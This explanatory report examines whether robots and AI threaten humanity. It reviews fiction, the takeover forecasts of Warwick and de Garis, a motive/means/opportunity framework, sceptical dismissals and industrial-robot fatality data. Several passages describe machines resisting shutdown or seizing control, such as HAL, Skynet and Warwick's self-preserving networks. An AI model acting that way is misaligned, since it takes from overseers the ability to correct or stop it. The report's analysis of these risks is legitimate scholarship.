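# Are Robots a Threat to Humanity? The Dismissals, the Popular Fear and the Serious Arguments

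## Robot rebellion in fiction and in the predictions of Warwick and de Garis

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically under computer control. Examples include welding arms in car plants, driverless taxis and drones that steer themselves. Playwrights and novelists raised the question of whether such machines could endanger humanity, and a handful of engineers took it up seriously towards the end of the twentieth century. Many people, including experts, have dismissed it, mostly because robots seem too unintelligent to be dangerous or because the idea comes from films.

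A threat to humanity means something on the scale of extinction, or a takeover, meaning a lasting loss of human control over the future to machines, by force or otherwise. This includes control that people hand over without a struggle, so it is somewhat wider than the notion Bales uses in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, in which AI systems seize power in a way that disempowers people. Industrial robots have killed workers who came within their reach, but those deaths are a matter of workplace safety, and nobody infers from them that the species is in danger.

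Much of the argument about "robots" is about machines that have no body. A disembodied AI acts only through computers and networks. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser or a code editor. A robot can also be one of these tools, so a system without a body may still be able to act through a robot's body.

### The plot from *R.U.R.* to *The Terminator*

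Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920), a Czech play about a factory for artificial workers, introduced the word *robot*, from *robota*, meaning forced labour or drudgery. Čapek's robots are flesh and blood, grown from synthetic organic matter, and their makers leave out whatever a worker does not need. Domin, who speaks for the factory, compares the business to making gasoline motors, which should have no tassels or ornaments. The trouble starts when one of the scientists experiments with restoring pain and heightened sensitivity. Radius, one of the enhanced robots, declares that he hates humans and wants to rule. Robots around the world receive a manifesto ordering them to exterminate the human race and to keep working. They storm the factory and spare one man, the builder Alquist, because he still works with his hands.

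The man the robots spared does not know how to make more of them. Helena, a visitor who came to plead for the robots' liberation and stayed, has burned the formula, so the robots will wear out and cannot be replaced. Čapek resolves this by having two robots fall in love, but the problem is real and applies to any takeover. Machines that need people to maintain and reproduce them have little reason to get rid of people.

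James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) avoids that difficulty with automated factories. A network of defence computers, Skynet, decides that all people are a threat, starts a nuclear war, and sends machines, some in human shape, to hunt the survivors. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet had become self-aware and that its operators had panicked and tried to shut it down.

Together, these works supply the plot that people have in mind when they speak of a robot rebellion. It assumes that the machines have humanlike bodies, that becoming conscious turns them against their makers, that they resent their makers or at least see them as enemies, and that they fight them in an open war. Fiction as a whole is more varied. In the 1966 novel *Colossus*, a defence computer takes control of the world to achieve the goal its designers gave it, preventing war. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space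 Odyssey*, kills most of the crew after concluding that their willingness to switch it off endangers the mission. Neither machine has a humanlike body or needs a grudge to act as it does. But the armed android became the stock image, and the dismissals are mostly aimed at it.

Isaac Asimov, who wrote many of the best-known robot stories, called the fear of robots the "Frankenstein complex". The name alludes to Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, in which Victor Frankenstein abandons his creature and later refuses to build it a mate, for fear of letting loose a race of devils on mankind. In Asimov's fiction, ordinary people suspect that robots will replace or dominate them, and they are most suspicious of the robots that most resemble humans. Yet the manufacturers normally build their robots to obey the Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction,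 allow one to come to harm. The fear therefore mostly reflects public attitudes rather than real danger, and the manufacturers treat it as a public relations problem. Sceptics have found the phrase useful ever since, but it assumes that robots are safe, which Asimov could simply write into his plots. Outside fiction, someone would have to show that the machines are safe before dismissing the fear of them as a complex.

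### Kevin Warwick: from superior intelligence to rule

Nonfiction predictions of machine rule are older than the word *robot*. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that people were creating their own successors, to whom man would become "what the horse and the dog are to man". According to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), Butler first concluded that the machines would probably treat people well, as a sensible farmer treats his livestock, because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring.

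Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, found no comfort in the comparison with animals. Cybernetics is the study of communication and control in humans and machines, and Warwick's laboratory was known for small wheeled robots that learned to avoid walls and follow one another. He asked a scientific meeting in 1995, "How do we treat other animals that are less intelligent than ourselves?" (Connor, 1995, *Machines 'could take over planet'*). According to the publisher's description, his book *March of the Machines* (Warwick, 1997) would show how the "Terminator" could become reality, and there was an urgent need for an anti-proliferation treaty.

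The argument is clearest in the newspaper essay that appeared the day after the book. Set out in steps, Warwick (1997), in *Come in humans, your time is up*, reasons more or less as follows:

1. Humans dominate the earth because they are more intelligent than every other animal, since plenty of animals are stronger or faster.
2. Machines will become more intelligent than humans.
3. Humans will give intelligent machines the power to act on the world, including military power.
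4. Once humans depend on the machines, they will be unable to switch them off.
5. The machines will then rule, and humans will live under them as animals now live under humans.

Warwick argues that machines' advantage lies in how they differ from people, and he allows that they may never think or be conscious in the human way. In Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), he listed their strengths as calculation, memory, speed and logic, together with senses that range over ultrasound, infrared and X-rays. In an interview with Christopher, in *Kevin Warwick*, he traced human dominance to intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it", and the essay explains how machines could get such power. A network that cannot act on the physical world could at most run the banks, the stock exchange and trade. But if a country builds an intelligent system that answers an attack with missiles or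 pilotless aircraft, with no human action in between, the system might decide to fire first, particularly if the other side has an intelligent system of its own. The country could not safely switch its system off, because that would leave it open to attack by the enemy's. As a civilian example, Warwick points to the Internet, which he thinks is too large and too necessary for anyone to turn off.

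The essay gives no reason for the machines to want to rule, though Warwick tries to give one in the book. *In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of the revised edition of the same name, reports that the danger in Warwick's account comes from machines that are given a goal of self-preservation or evolve one. The likeliest candidates are trading networks, whose speed leaves no time for human checks, and autonomous weapons such as cruise missiles. Such a goal would explain why a machine resists being switched off, but it falls well short of explaining the book's picture of the year 2050. *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg* (Fehlinger, 1999), a message to an Internet mailing list, reproduces part of the chapter, in which machines keep human labourers in camps, castrate them, trim their brains to remove anger and abstract thought, work them for almost sixteen hours a day from the age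 of twelve, and send them to the incinerator when they wear out, usually before thirty. Andrew adds that, elsewhere in the book, machines might hunt people for sport or stage gladiatorial combats.

Warwick's prediction only partly resembles the film plot. He invited the comparison, and the camps and gladiators in his scenario fit it. A machine whose only goal is to keep running has no use for blood sports, which seem borrowed from human cruelty. But the mechanism he describes has little in common with the films. He said in 1995 that the new life form might not look like the Terminator, and by "robot" he meant networks as much as machines with legs. His machines need no human kind of consciousness and no grievance. They also need not fight for power, at least at first, because armies and businesses give it to them for good short-term reasons.

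Andrew, who was broadly sympathetic, found two basic faults in Warwick's reasoning. Warwick for the most part equates intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes the first step of his argument nearly a tautology, since whatever dominates is by definition more intelligent. He also compares the wrong parties, a lone human brain and a machine that can expand without limit. The brain may well lose that contest, but the actual contest would be between a breakaway faction of machines and humans working with the machines that stayed loyal, which makes a takeover look rather less likely. Andrew himself worried about disasters short of a takeover, such as machines being enlisted in human wars, or people becoming so dependent on reliable systems that an unforeseen bug brings everything down.

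Warwick's predicted dates varied. In 1995 he said a computer would match some human thinking abilities in fifty years. The publisher's description of 1997 said that robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years, and in 1999 he told Salon that machine brains would equal human ones in twenty or thirty, between 2019 and 2029. None of the five steps depends on the date, but the urgency does. His remedy was for humans to join with the machines through implants. In 1998 he wore a capsule of electronics under the skin of his arm for nine days, so that doors and lights in his building responded to him, and he planned to connect his nervous system to a computer next. Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* quotes the maxim behind this, "The sword of life is intelligence". He told Scientific American that people who refused implants would be a subspecies, as cows are now.

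### Hugo de Garis: a war over whether to build the machines

Hugo de Garis, who led a group in Kyoto that was trying to build artificial brains, reached a bleak forecast by a different line of reasoning. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, an essay written in May 1989, de Garis (1990) uses "artilect", short for artificial intellect, to mean a machine far more intelligent than any person. He likens his colleagues to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about where splitting the atom might lead. But he argues that an artilect would be intelligent and outside human control, unlike a bomb, which is totally stupid and controlled by people.

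De Garis concedes that engineers will build machines that are fairly intelligent and entirely obedient. He worries about losing control of a machine that can redesign itself by trying out changes to its own structure and keeping the successful ones. Such a machine can judge changes to its lower-level parts by its higher-level goals, but it has nothing higher by which to judge a change at the highest level. In biology the standard is survival, and de Garis thinks that artilects may have no alternative. Any sympathy for people that the designers had put in at the start might then be lost, and a human observer could not tell, because following the changes would take a greater intellect than people have. Artilects short of materials might remove the hungriest of the inferior species, and de Garis points out that people feel no qualms about killing mosquitoes.

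De Garis's prediction is more careful than the film plot. He says only that hostilities cannot be excluded, and he doesn't assume that machines will awaken or hate humans. He also thought it quite credible that advanced artilects (artificial intellects) would lose interest in the earth and leave for the stars.

The war de Garis predicts, however, is between people. *The Artilect War*, a later paper that condenses a book of 2005, divides humanity into "Cosmists", who want to build artilects and regard doing so almost as a religion; "Terrans", who want to stop them; and "Cyborgs", who hope to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. In its scenario, household robots grow cleverer every year, and whether to build artilects becomes a party-political question. Assassins then go after the heads of brain-building companies, and saboteurs burn the factories. The Terrans strike first,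 reasoning that they would lose once artilects existed and that killing some millions of Cosmists is better than risking billions of human lives. The Cosmists have read the same arguments and are ready, and billions die in the war that follows.

Two calculations support the forecast, and both are weak. The first compares processing speeds. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with 10^4 connections each, and each connection signals at most about 10 bits a second, for a total of 10^16 bits a second. A hand-held device that stored one bit on each atom would hold about 10^24 bits, and if every atom switched in 10^-15 seconds it would process, de Garis says, roughly 10^40 bits a second (his own inputs multiply to 10^39). A device the size of an asteroid would reach 10^52, which is 10^36 times the brain's rate. He expected storage at one bit per atom by about 2020, but no such hand-held machine existed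 by then. Speed is also not the same as intelligence, as the paper partly acknowledges when it notes that the supercomputers of its day were close to the brain's rate but far from intelligent by human standards. The second calculation is weak because it extrapolates to billions of deaths from only three conflicts, the Napoleonic wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million).

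The political mechanism de Garis describes remains plausible despite his poor arithmetic. The Terrans could strike because many people believed somebody was about to build an artilect, even if none existed or would be hostile. De Garis used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build artilects, and reports that they split roughly in half, at most 60 to 40. People who chose to attend such a talk don't represent humanity as a whole, but the result does suggest that neither camp would be tiny. His forecast includes extermination and open war, as the films do, but people do the fighting, and the robot rebellion is only one side's belief about the future.

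### Three kinds of domination, and the test of motive, means and opportunity

Both predictions had critics, but most critics did not separate the questions that Warwick and de Garis had treated as one. Whitby and Oliver (2000) separated them in *How to Avoid a Robot Takeover*, a short paper replying to both men. They conclude that domination by intelligent machines is possible, but neither inevitable nor probable.

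Whitby and Oliver distinguish three situations. In tyranny, robots exert direct power over people against their will, as in Warwick's camps. In cultural reliance, people drift into dependence because they care more for comfort than for control, and eventually surrender power more or less willingly. In co-evolution, people and machines have both changed, the people perhaps through implants, until it is hard to say who dominates whom. Whitby and Oliver place both Warwick and de Garis under tyranny. That fits the outcomes both men dread, but Warwick's Internet that nobody can switch off is already a case of cultural reliance, and his implants are a plan for co-evolution.

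Whitby and Oliver also distinguish being overtaken from being taken over. Machines might surpass people in some or all abilities without ruling them, for instance by forming their own society and keeping away from humans. De Garis's artilects leaving for the stars would be an example. Being overtaken may hurt human pride, but it is not a loss of control, so an argument that machines will be cleverer than people does not by itself show that machines will govern them.

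The social scientist Perri 6 (the numeral is his surname) had argued that the idea of a machine takeover is incoherent. To gain power, robots would need a great deal of knowledge of the world, the capacity for judgement and the ability to act together, and to acquire these they would have to become "machine persons", full participants in human society. Their rise would then look much like any other group's rise to influence. Whitby and Oliver call this a powerful argument but reject it as a proof. They reply that knowledge may be hard to acquire without being out of reach, and they see no reason why purely rational machines could not judge or cooperate well enough. However, they defend only the logical possibility of a takeover. They also claim that one is improbable, but this relies less on findings about machines than on the hope that people in power will be sensible enough to install safeguards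 such as failsafe mechanisms and human final arbiters.

The most useful part of Whitby and Oliver's paper is its proposal to treat a robot takeover as a problem of crime prevention, and to ask how people can avoid creating the motive, the means and the opportunity for one. Whitby and Oliver do not define these terms, but their meaning is clear enough. A motive is something in the machine's goals that harming people or taking control would serve. Means are anything that allows harm on a large scale, such as weapons, control of infrastructure, money or human helpers. An opportunity is a chance to use them, which arises when people cannot supervise the machine, cannot stop it, or cannot do without it. On opportunity, Whitby and Oliver worry most about ubiquity, and suggest, a little mischievously, that having technology implanted, as Warwick did, is an excellent way to make sure it is always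 with you. They close with advice on the same three points, telling people not to connect machines to the world without good reason, not to let the contest depend on a single type of intelligence, and not to give machines the need or desire to take part.

From here on, this report applies these three questions to every argument about robots, including the dismissive ones. A robot that fails any one of them is an unlikely threat, so a dismissal can be short, but a case for danger has to satisfy all three. The test comes from criminal investigation, and it fits tyranny better than reliance, where people may lose control to machines that have no motive. It also leaves open whose motive counts. A weapon that selects its own targets may have no motive of its own, in which case the motive has to come from the people who built and deployed it.

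## The case that robots are too unintelligent to threaten humanity

To dismiss the threat, it is enough to show that robots lack motive, means or opportunity, and a common choice is means. The argument is that machines lack the competence to do large-scale harm, whatever their goals. In *Why robots won't rule the world*, a web page from about 2000 that gathered arguments against predictions of machine rule, Malcolm was surprised that so many well-educated people took such predictions seriously, and thought it worth explaining why the predictions are "silly". He was arguing against the prospect of any superintelligent machine replacing people as the dominant form of life, so besides the clumsiness of the robots of 2000, he needed a reason to think that later machines would stay clumsy.

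### Robots that get stuck against walls

*Robot Apocalypse*, a 2012 column by Randall Munroe, makes an entertaining version of this case. Munroe draws the web comic xkcd, and his first job after college was working on robots at NASA. Asked by a reader how long humanity would last in a robot uprising, he answers that the uprising would end quickly because the robots would break down or get stuck against walls. He supposes that somebody has reprogrammed every existing machine to attack people blindly, and he allows no new technology. He therefore assumes a motive and considers only what the machines could do.

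Most robots could do very little if they turned on people. In Munroe's scenario, experimental robots in laboratories would charge at the door and fall over, and the few that got through would attack a paper towel dispenser in a nearby bathroom. Phones would vibrate off tables onto people's toes. Factory robots are strong, but they are bolted to the floor, so people could walk away from them. Cars would be more dangerous. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year at an average of some 30 miles an hour, which puts more than ten million cars on the road at a typical moment. Munroe expects heavy casualties among their occupants, but not enough to decide the outcome, because drivers could still steer through a mechanical link to the wheels. Military drones come closest to the robots in films, but they would soon run out of fuel and missiles.

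Nuclear weapons weaken Munroe's humorous case that robots are too unintelligent to threaten humanity. People may have to turn the keys, but they act on information that computers pass on and display, and in his scenario that information is false. Some people would ignore a false order and some would obey it. Munroe offers the consolation that a nuclear explosion also produces an electromagnetic pulse, which destroys electronic circuits, so machines trying to take over would endanger themselves. But he began by assuming that the machines only attack, and such machines would have no reason to hold back. On that assumption, the scenario may well end in a nuclear war brought about by ordinary computers that don't need to move.

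Some readers drew a stronger conclusion from the column than it supports. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse* repeated the nuclear passage but still concluded that people can probably stop worrying. Munroe had not addressed the future, except to say that technology keeps improving and has a long way to go. Robots could soon open doors, and by early 2018 millions of people had watched a video, described in explain xkcd's *1955*, of one robot grasping a door handle and holding the door open for another. In the same year Munroe drew a timeline, xkcd's *Robot Future* (2018), on which the period that worries him begins when AI can control swarms of killer robots and ends before any AI rebels.

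People who say that robots are too stupid to be dangerous may mean that today's robots are incompetent, that future machines will be incompetent too, or that incompetent machines are harmless. The column supports only the first claim, and only for robots as they were in 2012. Its evidence applies to future machines only if there is some reason for the incompetence to last, and even lasting incompetence is not reassuring if incompetent machines can do great harm. Alan Bundy, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, offers a reason for the incompetence to last, and he does not claim that incompetent machines are harmless.

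### Bundy's argument

Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, a short opinion article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, replies to warnings by Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others that artificial intelligence might end the human race. His reasoning comes to this:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single scale on which machines are climbing towards the human level and past it.
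2. AI systems are highly expert in very narrow areas and have no ability elsewhere.
3. Machines with general intelligence are possible in principle but not near.
4. For the foreseeable future, therefore, AI systems will do harm by being too dumb for the tasks that people give them.
5. Harm of that kind falls on individuals and not on humanity.

The claim about dimensions is directed against the singularity, the supposed point at which artificial intelligence overtakes human intelligence and, in some versions, goes on to improve itself at an accelerating rate. The idea assumes that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale, like IQ, with each species at its own level. Warwick used such a scale in 1997 when he wrote, as his former colleague Mark Bishop recalls in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, that robots already had the brain power of an insect and would soon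 have that of a cat, with human-level machines to follow. Bundy, following the AI researcher Aaron Sloman, argues that there are many kinds of intelligence and that AI is progressing in many directions at once. He adds that faster chips alone would not produce a singularity, because progress also needs new algorithms and new concepts. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), writing in the same magazine that month, likewise hold that thinkers who warn of serious dangers from AI tacitly rely on the singularity. Some of them do, but the case against the singularity does not answer warnings that don't depend on it.

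The evidence that AI is narrow comes from four famous systems. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but could not move the pieces on a physical board. Boss, a self-driving car built by Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors, won a 2007 contest for driverless cars but could only drive. Watson, also from IBM, beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind for the board game Go, defeated the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, but it also needed a person to move its pieces. A "Big Switch", as Bundy calls it, could join such systems by sending each task to the right specialist, but he thinks this would miss how people combine different kinds of thinking in a single task.

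He thinks general intelligence is possible, because he believes science can understand human cognition and engineers will then be able to emulate it. But he expects a long wait, partly because sixty years of work since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the field began, had not produced it, and much of commonsense reasoning remained intractable. He had also lived through too many cycles of hype to expect the latest to deliver what the others had not. Other experts were saying similar things. Fortune's *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015) includes the judgement that the obstacles to replacing workers in tasks requiring adaptability, common sense and creativity "remain immense".

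Bundy's best argument is an analogy he borrows from Maggie Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science. People understand how birds fly and could build ever more accurate artificial birds, but the cost would keep rising, and aeroplanes and helicopters already serve well enough. Similarly, he expects that even after science has understood the human mind, people will build a "zoo" of very different machines, each as intelligent as its job requires. He expects their areas of dumbness to shrink but never disappear. This argument is stronger than the one from past hype because it would hold even if research went quickly.

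He does worry that people will credit a narrow system with intelligence it lacks. A person who played Go as well as AlphaGo would probably be clever in other ways, so people assume the same of the program. A diagnosis system might then recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it knows nothing about, and a self-driving car had already crashed in a situation nobody had anticipated. He wants designers to build systems that recognise when a task lies outside their competence, warn the user, and explain their reasoning in terms the user understands. He expects the victims to be individuals, such as patients and passengers, but he allows that dumb machines could threaten humanity if, for instance, people let them launch weapons of mass destruction on their own. He also names the automation of most jobs as a potential existential threat.

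### Whether AI systems are still narrow

Bundy's description of AI systems was fair when he wrote it in 2016. TimesLIVE's *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence*, a syndicated New York Times article of 2015, noted that a DeepMind program had mastered simple video games but carried nothing it learned in one game over to the next. This ability, called transfer learning, was at best a research topic. Even then, Myriam Abramson, a reader of the magazine, protested that Bundy's article rested on a false premise. Bundy replied in their published exchange that AI systems were narrow because nobody had yet achieved general intelligence, "a goal that still looks distant", and not merely because designers had chosen to make them so. He had picked the four systems that people most often cited as signs of progress.

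The systems that people cite today are different because a single model can do mathematics, write software and hold a conversation, and by 2026 few people find this remarkable. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as the general-purpose model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, scored 94.6 per cent, by the company's account, on that year's AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school pupils. In September OpenAI reported that the same model had solved eleven of the twelve problems at the world finals of the main programming contest for university teams, and that an experimental model had solved the last. People were also using GPT-5 to translate, summarise and draft letters. Google DeepMind had announced in July 2025 that a version of its language model, Gemini, had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written out the proofs in ordinary language.

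These are companies' reports about their own products, and contest problems are short, with answers that a judge can check. They provide little evidence of how a model would manage a long project with no clear finish. But a single system that is good at several quite different things is enough to refute the premise that an AI system's expertise is "non-existent" outside a narrow area. The Big Switch is not a defense of the premise either, because no dispatcher sends the algebra to one specialist program and the letter to another.

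The analogy with flight has also held up poorly so far. It depends on generality being an expensive extra that few customers would pay for. Training a large language model is expensive, but the developer can sell the same model for thousands of different purposes, which makes generality fairly cheap for each of them. Specialised systems may yet replace general ones for some purposes, and they are often still the sensible choice for controlling machinery, but some AI systems are now very versatile.

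The claim that intelligence has many dimensions still holds. A model that can win a mathematics medal may still fail at things a child finds easy, and skill with symbols does not bring manual skill. No single number describes such uneven abilities, so the question of whether AI has reached "the human level" may have no good answer. Bundy's forecast that the areas of dumbness would narrow without vanishing looks sound, though they have narrowed much faster than he expected.

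However, the same point also weakens the dismissal. If intelligence were a single scale, a machine below the human level would be inferior in every way, and people could relax until it drew level. With many dimensions, there is no such moment. A machine might be far better than people at finding flaws in software, about as good at persuading them, and hopeless at walking through a door. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess even though it could do nothing else. Whether a machine is dangerous depends on which abilities a particular kind of harm requires, and some kinds require only a few.

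The remaining claim is that general intelligence is not near. Experts still disagree about this in 2026, partly because they disagree about what would count. But even a distant danger is still a danger. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had dismissed warnings about superintelligence on much the same ground, and MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that pointing out a long-term risk is not the same as calling it imminent. It lists Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among those who pointed to the risks, none of whom, as far as its authors know, ever called superintelligence imminent. Bundy can fairly say that other problems were more pressing in 2016, but his reasons for expecting a long wait do not support the stronger claim in his title.

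### Whether harm requires understanding

Bishop, of Goldsmiths, University of London, argues in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* that computers lack genuine understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight, and that more computing power will never supply them. This is a more radical reason for expecting machines to fall short, and no contest result could refute it.

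Bishop bases his argument about understanding on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagines carrying out a computer program by hand to produce sensible replies to questions in Chinese, although the characters mean nothing to him. He argues that a computer running the same program would understand no more of the conversation than he does. Bishop extends this argument to the neural networks that learned to pick out cats in YouTube videos, and he has some experimental support for the claim that they did not learn what people know about cats. Researchers found that a change to an image too slight for a person to notice could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures.

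His argument about consciousness, which he calls Dancing with Pixies, is a reductio of the claim that running a certain program is enough to give a robot experiences. While the program runs on a given input, the computer passes through a definite series of states. A rock also passes through a series of states in that time, and one can pair its states with the computer's, one for one. By that standard the rock is also running the program, so if the claim is true, the rock must have the same experiences as the robot, and so must a cup of tea. Bishop concludes that anyone who finds this absurd should reject the claim.

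The argument about mathematics comes from the physicist Roger Penrose and rests on Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. For any consistent formal system that can prove certain basic truths of arithmetic, there is a true arithmetical statement that the system cannot prove. Penrose holds that human mathematicians can nevertheless see that the statement is true, so their insight cannot consist in following the rules of such a system, which is all that a computer can do. Bishop acknowledges that critics have attacked this reasoning extensively. From the three arguments he infers a "humanity gap", by which he means that a human mind working with an AI will always be more powerful than that AI alone.

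Philosophers dispute all of these arguments, but even if they all succeed, they do not rule out a dangerous machine. The arguments about understanding and consciousness concern what goes on inside a machine and set no limit on what it does. Searle's example depends on the program replying as well as a native speaker. A machine might likewise plan a break-in, write the software for it and talk its way past a guard without understanding a word. Penrose's argument does imply a difference in performance, but only on some special mathematical statements, which a machine would not need in order to crash a power grid.

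The humanity gap is more relevant, because people defending themselves against machines will have machines of their own. Andrew said much the same in answer to Warwick. But the claim compares an AI with a person who can use that same AI, and the people in danger may have a weaker one, none at all, or no time to consult it.

Bishop accepts most of this. He doubts that a machine could form goals of its own, but he regards machines without understanding as dangerous, above all as weapons. His shorter article, *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, allows that AI may be an existential threat without ever becoming more intelligent than people. He gives a lighter example from April 2011, when two competing pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly* to $23,698,655.93. The programs had no understanding of what a book was, and a little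 would have stopped them both. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is quoted in an article carried by TimesLIVE as saying that the mistake lies in "thinking that there is only a threat if there is consciousness".

### Deaths caused by industrial robots

Factory accidents also show that a machine does not need intelligence to be dangerous. On 25 January 1979, a fault in the automated inventory system at a Ford plant in Michigan meant that Robert Williams, aged 25, had to climb into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026), the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind. Nobody found his body for half an hour. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a safety fence that would have cut the power if he had opened it, then accidentally started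 the robot. His colleagues did not know how to stop it. Both were simple machines that carried out their programmed motions regardless of what was in the way.

Robot-related deaths at work are rare. In *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", checked each case by hand, and found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of them. In 32 cases the robot struck the victim while moving under its own power, and in at least 24 someone was servicing it, often clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The number of deaths hardly changed, with 19 in the first thirteen years and 22 in the next thirteen, although yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017.

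The count is probably too low, as Layne believes, because it misses any case whose description lacks the right keywords. EHS Today reports that an earlier tally by the same government institute found at least 61 deaths over a shorter period, from 1992 to 2015. The two figures differ, but both amount to between one and three deaths a year nationwide.

Injuries are far more common than deaths. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, 85 per cent of which involved a week or less away from work. Six workers were left permanently unable to work, and one claim was for a death. Yearly claims fell by about half over the two decades, which the researchers attribute partly to better safety standards. They still cite 41 as the national number of deaths. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial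 Robots* counts 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured their operators, nearly all in manufacturing.

The recent deaths look much like the early ones. In April 2025 a robot arm pinned Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old mechanic, to a conveyor at an engine plant in Michigan. His widow's lawsuit alleges that somebody bypassed a safety mechanism with a special key, according to Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, which cites the Detroit News. On 21 September 2026 two workers at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea, crawled under a packing robot that had stopped. One came out and, police believe, restarted the robot, mistakenly thinking the other had come out too. The other, a man in his forties, died four days later, according to the Seoul daily 서울신문's *로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져* (2026).

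Such accidents are the kind of harm that Bundy acknowledges, and they show that incompetent machines can be dangerous. They also show why the harm has been limited to individuals. An industrial robot can injure only people within reach of its arm, and an accident in Goseong does not make one in Michigan more likely. More robots may mean more deaths, but because the accidents are independent of one another, the deaths never add up to a threat to humanity.

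That protection comes from how people have deployed the machines, not from the machines' stupidity. It weakens wherever the same faulty program runs in many places at once, automated systems react to each other faster than people can follow, or a single machine controls something very large. Bundy himself cites the "flash crash" of 2010, in which very fast trading programs showed how vulnerable society is to the collapse of its financial system. The physicist Max Tegmark described the general danger to TimesLIVE as a computer "competent in one very narrow area, to a bad degree". Narrow competence therefore limits the harm to individuals only if people keep such machines away from anything whose failure would be catastrophic.

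## Why the fear is ridiculed, and how widely it is dismissed today

Bundy gave reasons that a reader can check, but many people dismiss the subject without giving any. They do so because the danger sounds like a film plot, an expert who discusses it may look foolish, earlier forecasters got their dates wrong, or talk of distant catastrophe seems to distract from the harm AI is doing now. These causes explain much of the ridicule, but they do not show that the danger is unreal.

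### The association with films

The ridicule usually starts with the image of an armed android. In *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI* (2023), Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California with a graduate degree in AI, wrote that films, sensational news and people's worst imaginings had long depicted the danger as "evil robots with red laser eyes". He said in WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* (2024) that the average American, if asked about the main dangers of AI, would give an answer from a *Terminator* film.

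Researchers have also dismissed the fear. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, by the journalist Matthew Yglesias, quotes a BBC article that compared how *The Terminator* affected opinions of AI with how *Jaws* affected opinions of sharks. In the BBC article, Edward Grefenstette, a research scientist at Facebook, said of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI, "that's not going to happen". But people know that *Jaws* exaggerates because they can count shark attacks, and there is no such count for machines that do not exist yet.

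Some people who ridicule the evil robots of film still take the danger of AI seriously. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Stuart Russell calls Hollywood's armies of spontaneously evil robots "just silly", but argues that nobody should dismiss the problem of machines that pursue the wrong objective very well. In *Domination*, an essay on AI risk, Butterick disagrees with Rep. Jay Obernolte, who defended light regulation by saying that AI's dangers do not include an army of evil robots. Butterick agrees about the army, but only because a machine would have simpler and cheaper methods than humanoid soldiers. In July 2026, Obernolte introduced a bill that would set a national standard for auditing the largest AI developers and reporting catastrophic risk, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced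 AI* (2026).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, found that when he tried to introduce the subject, people brought up films about it more than half the time. He calls reasoning from them the fallacy of generalizing from fictional evidence. A storyteller has to choose one outcome and fill in the details, and chooses it because it makes a good story, whereas a forecaster can list several outcomes and give each a probability. Few films show humanity dying out without warning, because that would leave little to show on screen. Yudkowsky thinks people treat *The Terminator* rather like a historical case, as if its war had happened on another planet, even though hardly anyone takes it for a prophecy.

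That is a warning to believers, who may come to expect a war with robots because they have seen one so vividly on film. It applies equally to sceptics, because a silly film is not evidence either way about whether machines will rebel or are safe. A debate that opens by refuting Skynet may never reach the machines that somebody might build.

People who take the danger seriously disagree about whether to accept the comparison with the Terminator films. On a podcast in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper called robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" ridiculous and said such stories had damaged work on AI risk. A pseudonymous writer, skluug, replied that Skynet feels no loathing and attacks only to preserve itself. skluug argues that the films contain the two claims that matter, that AI may become more powerful than people and that it may not share their goals. In skluug's view, speakers who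 deny the resemblance and then describe machines exterminating humanity will confuse their audience, and the denial is dishonest if its real purpose is to avoid looking silly.

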